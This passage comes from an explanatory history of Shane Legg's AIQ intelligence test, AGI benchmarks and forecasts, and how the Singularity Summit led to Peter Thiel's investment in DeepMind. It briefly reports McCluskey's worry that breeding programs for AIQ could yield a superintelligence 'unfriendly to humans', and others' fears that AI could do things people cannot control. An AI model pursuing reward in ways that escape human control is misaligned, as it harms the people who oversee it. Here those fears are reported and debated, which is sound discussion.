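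MC-AIXI's first place is weak evidence for the test, because MC-AIXI approximates the agent that by definition maximises the underlying formula. The order of the other agents is better evidence, since nobody designed them with AIQ in mind, but they are all simple programs. Legg and Veness tested no people, and they acknowledged that such an experiment cannot prove a test of intelligence correct. It can only show that an approximate form of the theory behaves as expected.

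### Whose idea of simplicity?

The most serious objection concerns the reference machine, the computer or programming language in which the test measures the length of programs. A task that takes ten symbols in one language may take a thousand in another, which changes the task's weight. Someone could design a language in which chess is a one-bit program. Chess would then carry half the total weight, and the test would rate Deep Blue as highly intelligent for playing chess alone.

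Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that the measure is biased unless something constrains the choice of machine. He also proved a "no free lunch" result for a simplified, finite version. Such results show that if all environments count equally, all agents score the same, because for every environment that rewards a choice, another punishes it. So the measure has to favour some environments, and someone has to choose which ones.

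Legg and Veness replied that a simple and natural machine should give sensible results. BF was the first they tried, and the results hardly changed when they altered its details, such as by using 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5. They admitted this was only one data point. They also thought a simple machine would favour small, abstract puzzles, while a machine resembling the real world would be a better guide to usefulness but much harder to build.

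Four years later, Hutter himself strengthened the objection in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), written with Jan Leike. The paper describes a reference machine on which one of the simplest environments punishes the agent forever if it departs from a fixed routine. An AIXI that measures simplicity on this machine never tries anything else, so it never learns that its actual environment carries no such punishment. With a suitable choice of machine, almost any fixed routine can score close to the maximum. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

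This rules out a single absolute scale for all possible minds. It matters less for AIQ as a practical test, because researchers who agree to use BF can still compare their programs. But a high AIQ would then mean skill at short BF programs, and someone would have to show that this skill predicts performance on anything else.

### A rival test, and a worry about breeding

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed a test for subjects of any kind, speed or level of intelligence. They called it an "anytime" test because the examiner can stop it at any time, and the estimate improves the longer the test runs. The difficulty adapts to the subject's performance, and a program's running time counts towards its complexity, which makes the complexity computable. Legg and Veness welcomed the idea and adopted its convention that random behaviour should score zero.

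In a 2011 trial of a related test, Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave people and a basic Q-learning program the same small environments, with three, six or nine states. The people did no better than the program, which relies on a lookup table, so the test misses much of what people usually mean by intelligence. Legg and Veness suspected that the random patterns in these environments suited algorithms better than people. AIQ may have the same weakness, since Legg and Veness inspected BF environments of about 30 symbols and found many of them incomprehensible.

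McCluskey liked the idea of a yearly chart comparing the best program's AIQ with that of some smart humans, which might show when machines would catch up. But he worried that an automatic test could also serve as a "fitness function" for genetic programming, in which a computer makes random changes to many programs, keeps the highest scorers and repeats. With enough computing power, he thought, this would probably produce a superhuman intelligence that was "almost certainly unfriendly to humans". AIQ doesn't measure how an agent treats people, so selecting for it would favour only success at collecting reward. McCluskey was confident that the computing power did not yet exist. The computation required is a real obstacle, because every candidate program would have to take the whole test. The leading models of 2026 came from training neural networks rather than from genetic programming.

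McCluskey raised the danger himself. In his account of the talk, Legg discusses the test and its environments but no risks. Legg had certainly thought about the risks, though. The outline of another talk from his time at the Gatsby Unit ends with the question of whether building a superintelligent machine is a good idea, and in a 2011 interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

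### Why developers now use suites of tasks

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) suggested replacing the set of all computable environments with games, which are easier to run and closer to what people find challenging. DeepMind's Atari work used much the same idea, with one program learning dozens of games. In August 2025 Google DeepMind and the data science site Kaggle opened Game Arena, where language models play games such as chess against each other.

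For AGI as a whole, Google DeepMind turned to comparisons with people. *Levels of AGI* (2023), which Legg wrote with Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, grades systems by the share of skilled adults they match or outperform. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile, "expert" the 90th and "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A separate scale distinguishes narrow systems from general ones. The paper keeps one principle from Legg's talk, that what matters is what a system can do, not how it does it. It places ChatGPT at the lowest general level, "emerging", but leaves the choice of tests for later.

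On 17 March 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced an attempt to fill that gap. The framework divides cognition into ten abilities, which Endigest lists as perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Researchers would test a model on tasks for each ability, give the same tasks to a representative sample of people, and see where the model falls in the human range. Outsiders were invited to write some of the tests in a hackathon with $200,000 in prizes.

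The company's latest suite tests reliability with 544 simple everyday questions. Kelly (2026) introduced it on 24 November in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. A model has to answer correctly every time, not just once (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Most benchmarks measure the hardest problem a model can solve, which can hide occasional failures on easy ones.

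Test suites are now more useful than AIQ. A BF program exchanges meaningless symbols with the agent, so it cannot test whether a language model understands a contract or notices that a customer is upset. Developers usually define AGI by comparison with people, and AIQ has no scale based on human performance. Current models are also much better at some tasks than others, and a single number would hide the weaknesses that their developers most want to find. Legg and Veness had themselves hoped for a set of tests that measured different aspects of intelligence.

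The formula was meant to solve a problem that the suites still have. In 2007 Legg and Hutter criticised a proposal to test machines with batteries of human intelligence tests. They argued that a computer might pass with a collection of special tricks and be nearly useless at anything else, and that adding more tests would still require someone to decide which ones to add. The ten abilities were chosen carefully, but they still reflect somebody's judgment about what to test. The hackathon for Humanity's First Exam instead offers $50,000 to people who find tasks that the best models still fail, which has some chance of revealing weaknesses the designers never thought of.

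The universal measure is still used in theoretical work. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, describe "Universal AI" as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. They use it to reason about systems more capable than large organisations of people, for which a human percentile would be useless.

### Legg's forecasts

Legg was forecasting AGI before he had a test for it. In 2009 he published a probability curve for its arrival on his blog. According to Aigazine, the most likely date was in the mid-2020s and the mean was about 2028. The mean was later because the curve had a long tail, which allowed for the chance that AGI would take much longer. At the end of 2010 he left the forecast unchanged.

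His forecast has hardly changed since. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gave even odds of "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, by 2028. "Full AGI", which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, would follow three to six years later. According to Digg, on 25 November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%.

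This is an impressive record for a forecast from 2009, when few AI researchers would discuss such dates. Legg himself says that minimal AGI has not arrived, so the forecast is not yet a success. The comparison is also slightly generous to him, because the 2009 forecast was for roughly human-level AGI, while minimal AGI requires only what most people can do.

Legg based his forecasts on the hardware curve that his talk had proposed to supplement, not on AIQ. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he had formed his view around 2001, after reading Kurzweil on the growth of computing power. An agreed curve for intelligence would have been useful in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declared that the age of AGI had begun, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia agreed. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面*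 that Legg told the Financial Times this was premature. He doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition, which requires a system to do most economically valuable cognitive work.

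## How did the Summit lead to Peter Thiel's investment in DeepMind?

Hassabis and Legg went to the Summit to find money for a company, and Thiel was the investor they most wanted to meet. Yudkowsky introduced them to him, Hassabis opened with a remark about chess, and the founders made their pitch the next day. By the end of 2010, Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, had invested about £1.4 million in DeepMind. Published accounts differ on where the first conversation happened, when the company began, and who at Founders Fund deserves credit for the investment.

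### How the founders met

Legg came to AGI through people who later ran or spoke at the Summit. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of the OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman, traces Legg's interest to a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000 at Goertzel's AI company, where Legg worked. At the time, Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence built as soon as possible, and he started the Singularity Institute that year for that purpose. He turned to its dangers a few years later. Legg later suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, who used it as the title of a book.

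Legg and Hassabis met at UCL. The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, had known Hassabis since their school days, according to Hodson.

Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis at length for his history of DeepMind, told the podcaster Tim Ferriss in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* that a 2009 lecture by Legg "caused the foundation of DeepMind". In the lecture, Legg predicted that superintelligence would arrive in about 2030 and might do things people could not control. When someone in the audience asked how to stop it, Legg giggled as he repeated the question. Mallaby thinks Legg laughed because human extinction is too absurd to contemplate with a straight face.

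It is probably too strong to say that the Summit caused DeepMind's founding, since by Mallaby's account Hassabis had wanted to build powerful AI since he was 17. But Legg was one of the few scientists at UCL who would have publicly predicted when such AI would arrive, and he also knew Yudkowsky, who knew Thiel.

### Why they needed Thiel

In 2010 a company that proposed to build AGI had no product and could not say when it would have one. Software could not reliably recognise a cat in a photograph. A prominent AI researcher told Hassabis his plan was "just nonsense", according to *Investor relations is shaping the future*, an article in the newsletter The Breakdown that draws on Mallaby's book.

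London had few investors who would take such a risk. At a 2026 event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Mallaby described Hassabis's attempt to raise money for his games studio in the late 1990s. A self-described venture capitalist took Hassabis to lunch, gave him far too much to drink and offered him a job as a currency trader.

The best prospect for funding in 2010 was David Gammon, a former investment banker who backed young technology companies. He was ready to invest, but only if Hassabis and Suleyman came to his home and also persuaded his wife and three sons, the youngest of whom was still in middle school. The founders needed the money badly enough to agree, and the family voted unanimously in favour. Gammon also had unusual motives, telling Mallaby that AGI had a deeply religious aspect and amounted to finding "God's algorithm".

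Thiel had far more money and already supported the Singularity Institute. Hodson reports that in his talk at the 2009 Summit, Thiel said his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to come, not that robots would rise up. He thought the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. Such an investor would not need persuading that AGI was worth building, and might not insist on a product first.

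This is a guess at the founders' reasoning, because Hodson found no statement from Hassabis about why he wanted Thiel in particular. Hassabis's effort to reach Thiel is better documented. Hodson wrote in 2019 that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Summit, and that the lecture was an "alibi" for a minute with Thiel. Hassabis had refused to be interviewed for that article, and most of its sources were anonymous, but he later confirmed the main point in *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history of the AI companies: "I was preparing for that meeting for a year."

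### The party and the pitch

According to Metz and colleagues, the first meeting took place at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco town house, and Yudkowsky made the introduction. Legg had already introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit, according to *Book review*, a post about Mallaby's history on the blog Millicosm.

There was a chessboard in the living room. Hassabis had once been the second-best player in the world in his age group, and he knew that Thiel loved chess. He talked about the bishop and the knight instead of describing his company. Players usually value each piece at about three pawns, but they have different strengths. A bishop can cross the board in one move but stays on squares of one colour, while a knight moves only a short way but can jump over other pieces and eventually reach any square. According to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis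 is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), he told Thiel that the best players understood the strengths of each.

Thiel was interested and asked for a meeting the following day, when Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman pitched DeepMind to him. Hassabis said in a 2017 talk that Thiel "decided to invest within the first meeting", but Hagey describes weeks of negotiation. The two accounts can both be right if Thiel agreed in principle in August and settled the terms later. Hassabis also said that it took longer to convince Thiel that there were good reasons to stay in London, because Thiel had never invested outside the United States and thought a big technology company could succeed only in Silicon Valley.

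It is less clear whether the party came before or after the talks. The Independent's reporter described an opening reception at Thiel's apartment, which suggests an early date. Hodson's version implies that Hassabis spoke first and met Thiel afterwards. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Mallaby said that Hassabis used the chess line on Thiel at the conference and went to Thiel's house only for the pitch. There may also have been two parties, since the venue is described both as an apartment and as a town house.

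The best evidence that the chess conversation took place at the house is what Hassabis himself told Metz and colleagues about the evening. Mallaby was shortening a long story for an audience. The order of events would matter more if the lecture had won Thiel over, but none of these accounts places him at either talk. The Summit mainly helped by bringing the founders into the same room as Thiel, with somebody he knew to introduce them.

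### When DeepMind began

The company already had its name in August. Hodson reports that the opening slide of Hassabis's talk had a blue swirl in the lower right corner with "DeepMind" printed underneath. Metz and colleagues mention the naming only after Thiel's decision to invest, but they may not have meant this as the order of events, and a slide in a recorded talk is better evidence than the order of a newspaper story. The name alluded to deep learning, which trains networks with many layers on large amounts of data, to neuroscience, and to Deep Thought, the supercomputer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

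There was no company behind the logo yet. Hodson gives the official founding date as 15 November 2010, but Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* shows that the company was incorporated on 23 September as Friars 2022 Limited and took its present name on 15 November. Friars 2022 was probably a shelf company, which a law firm sets up in advance so that a client can take it over quickly. On 8 December the company filed papers appointing Hassabis as a director and removing Tom Pickthorn.

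Those papers are consistent with The Breakdown's date for the investment, December 2010. So the founders had a name in August, a legal company in September and Thiel's money in December. Metz and colleagues write that the founders were building their "dream machine" by that fall, so some of the work may well have started before the money arrived.

### Who invested, and how much

The sums in the various accounts look different, but they describe the same investment:

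| Source | Investor | Amount | Share of DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodson | Thiel | £1.4 million of a £2 million total | Not given |
| Metz and colleagues | Thiel and his firm | £1.4 million, or roughly $2.25 million | Not given |
| The Breakdown | Founders Fund | $2.3 million | Nearly half |
| Mallaby, to Ferriss | Founders Fund | $2 million | Half |

At the exchange rate of the time, £1.4 million was about $2.2 million. The £2 million figure covers the whole round, including other investors, and Mallaby was rounding when he spoke to Ferriss. An investment of $2.3 million for nearly half the company valued DeepMind at just under $5 million.

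Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who became a major donor to research on AI risk, took no part in DeepMind's first funding round. He has himself corrected the common claim that he was an original backer alongside Thiel. His investment fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

Thiel was interested but kept his distance. Mallaby told Ferriss that the real enthusiast was Luke Nosek, who had worked with Thiel at PayPal and became one of the first partners at Founders Fund. Nosek had pushed the firm to keep putting more money into SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and by 2010 was looking for the next Musk. Other partners objected to investing in London, which to them was "just off the map". Nosek promised to fly there for board meetings, and Mallaby credits him with getting the investment "across the line".

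Most venture partnerships vote on investments, so a few doubters can block one. Thiel thought this produced a portfolio of companies that nobody objected to, while nearly all the profit in venture capital comes from a few improbable successes. He let individual partners at his firm back what they believed in, which made a single partner's enthusiasm important.

In 2017, Hassabis recalled the decision to invest as Thiel's and didn't mention Nosek. The two accounts are fairly compatible, since Thiel could have said yes at the first meeting and left Nosek to persuade colleagues and attend board meetings for years. The short version, in which Thiel funds DeepMind after a clever remark about chess, omits most of this later work.

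### Musk, Google and OpenAI

Thiel's investment also led to Hassabis meeting Musk about two years later, at a Founders Fund conference. The two then had lunch in the SpaceX cafeteria, where Musk said that a colony on Mars would protect humanity from disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work so long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there. Musk had not thought of that, and soon invested in DeepMind to follow the technology closely.

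Founders Fund was meanwhile losing interest. As DeepMind needed larger sums, the other partners asked what the product would be. Hassabis thought anyone who asked this did not understand what AGI meant, since it would change every product. He hoped to raise $65 million in the third round, but Founders Fund withdrew a promised $10 million at the last moment. He found a replacement just in time, though DeepMind nearly missed payroll.

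Accounts of this retreat also differ. According to a review of Mallaby's history posted on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, Thiel had given up on further investment by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds it bizarre that Thiel would have considered DeepMind too mainstream in 2012. Mallaby told Ferriss that Founders Fund put some money into the third round but refused to lead it.

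Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he considered the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. But money was getting harder to raise, and large companies had begun to bid for AI researchers. Google paid $44 million for Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students after an auction in 2012. Musk played a part too by boasting of his stake in DeepMind to Larry Page, then Google's chief executive. He also tried to buy the company, but Hassabis turned him down because Musk did not have enough computing power.

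Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $650 million. According to Hodson, Thiel and the other early investors earned a 5,000% return. Facebook had offered the founders more, but would not accept their two conditions: no military use of DeepMind's technology, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists to oversee any AGI. Hodson's sources describe a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology. One source said that all three founders sat on the board, which would make it less independent than the founders' condition suggests.

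The ethics board first met at SpaceX on 14 August 2015, five years to the day after Hassabis's talk at the Summit. Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, both attended. About a month earlier, Musk had quarrelled with Page, who called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital life. By the end of the year Musk and Altman had founded OpenAI as a rival to Google, with Hoffman among its backers. Hassabis felt that Musk and Hoffman had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used them to double-cross him.

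The safety terms did not last. The Millicosm reviewer calls the plan a complete failure because the oversight committee no longer exists, Google has fully absorbed DeepMind, and the merged company sells military technology to the government.

### Did people who feared AI start the race to build it?

Altman made the strongest version of this claim in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had a motive for saying this, since Yudkowsky was among his harshest critics, but the part about DeepMind is true, because Yudkowsky's Institute ran the Summit and he made the introduction himself.

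Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Hassabis had "no plan B" and that nobody besides Thiel was crazy enough to invest. David Gammon's investment complicates that claim. IQ Capital lists DeepMind among the companies that Rockspring, the firm Gammon founded in 2001, has funded and advised. Hassabis later told Mallaby, "I couldn't have got this off the ground without David Gammon."

Gammon probably could not have replaced Thiel. If his money was part of the £2 million round, he put in at most £600,000, which would have paid for far fewer scientists. Without the Summit, Hassabis would most likely have started smaller and looked for more money over the next two years. In 2012 Hinton's group showed how well neural networks could recognise images, a result that owed nothing to the Summit, and companies were soon paying millions for people who could build such networks. With his record,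 Hassabis could probably have raised money then. The introduction to Thiel therefore seems to have brought DeepMind forward by a couple of years and made it stronger, but it did not start the boom in AI.

The link to OpenAI is more direct. Musk wanted a rival laboratory because Google owned DeepMind and he distrusted Page. If DeepMind had been smaller or founded later, Google might not have owned it by 2015, and Musk would have had less reason to act. Even so, founding OpenAI took several further decisions by people who had not been part of the introduction at Thiel's house, and the Institute could hardly have foreseen those decisions in 2010.

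The founders saw no conflict between building AGI and worrying about it. Suleyman told Metz and colleagues that the technology would bring huge benefits, and that the aim was "to mitigate the downsides", not to stop or pause its development. Hassabis hoped to gather the best researchers into one careful project, which people sometimes compared to the Manhattan Project. If AGI is coming anyway, it is better for cautious people to build it first, and a team far ahead of everyone else has time to slow down when it finds a problem.

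This argument works only while there is one such team. Anyone who accepts it but distrusts the leading team has an equally good reason to start another laboratory, and then none of them can slow down without falling behind. Musk and Altman reasoned this way about Google. In 2021 a group led by Dario Amodei left OpenAI, which they thought had become too commercial, and founded Anthropic, aiming to keep much tighter control over AI. Mallaby observed that all the early AI laboratories began with people saying they must not destroy humanity.

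Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer is not convinced, and points out that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China have agreed to limit nuclear weapons. He thinks Musk and Altman set off the race for reasons that had little to do with China.

Yudkowsky has also blamed OpenAI, writing in 2021 that its launch had destroyed an early spirit of cooperation among AI developers and badly damaged humanity's chances of survival. He now opposes any attempt to build superintelligence, even by cautious laboratories. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call for an international halt to its development.

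Thiel still worries more about stagnation than about AI. In private lectures in San Francisco in autumn 2025, he argued that the Antichrist of this century would be someone who wanted to stop all science, and gave Yudkowsky as an example.
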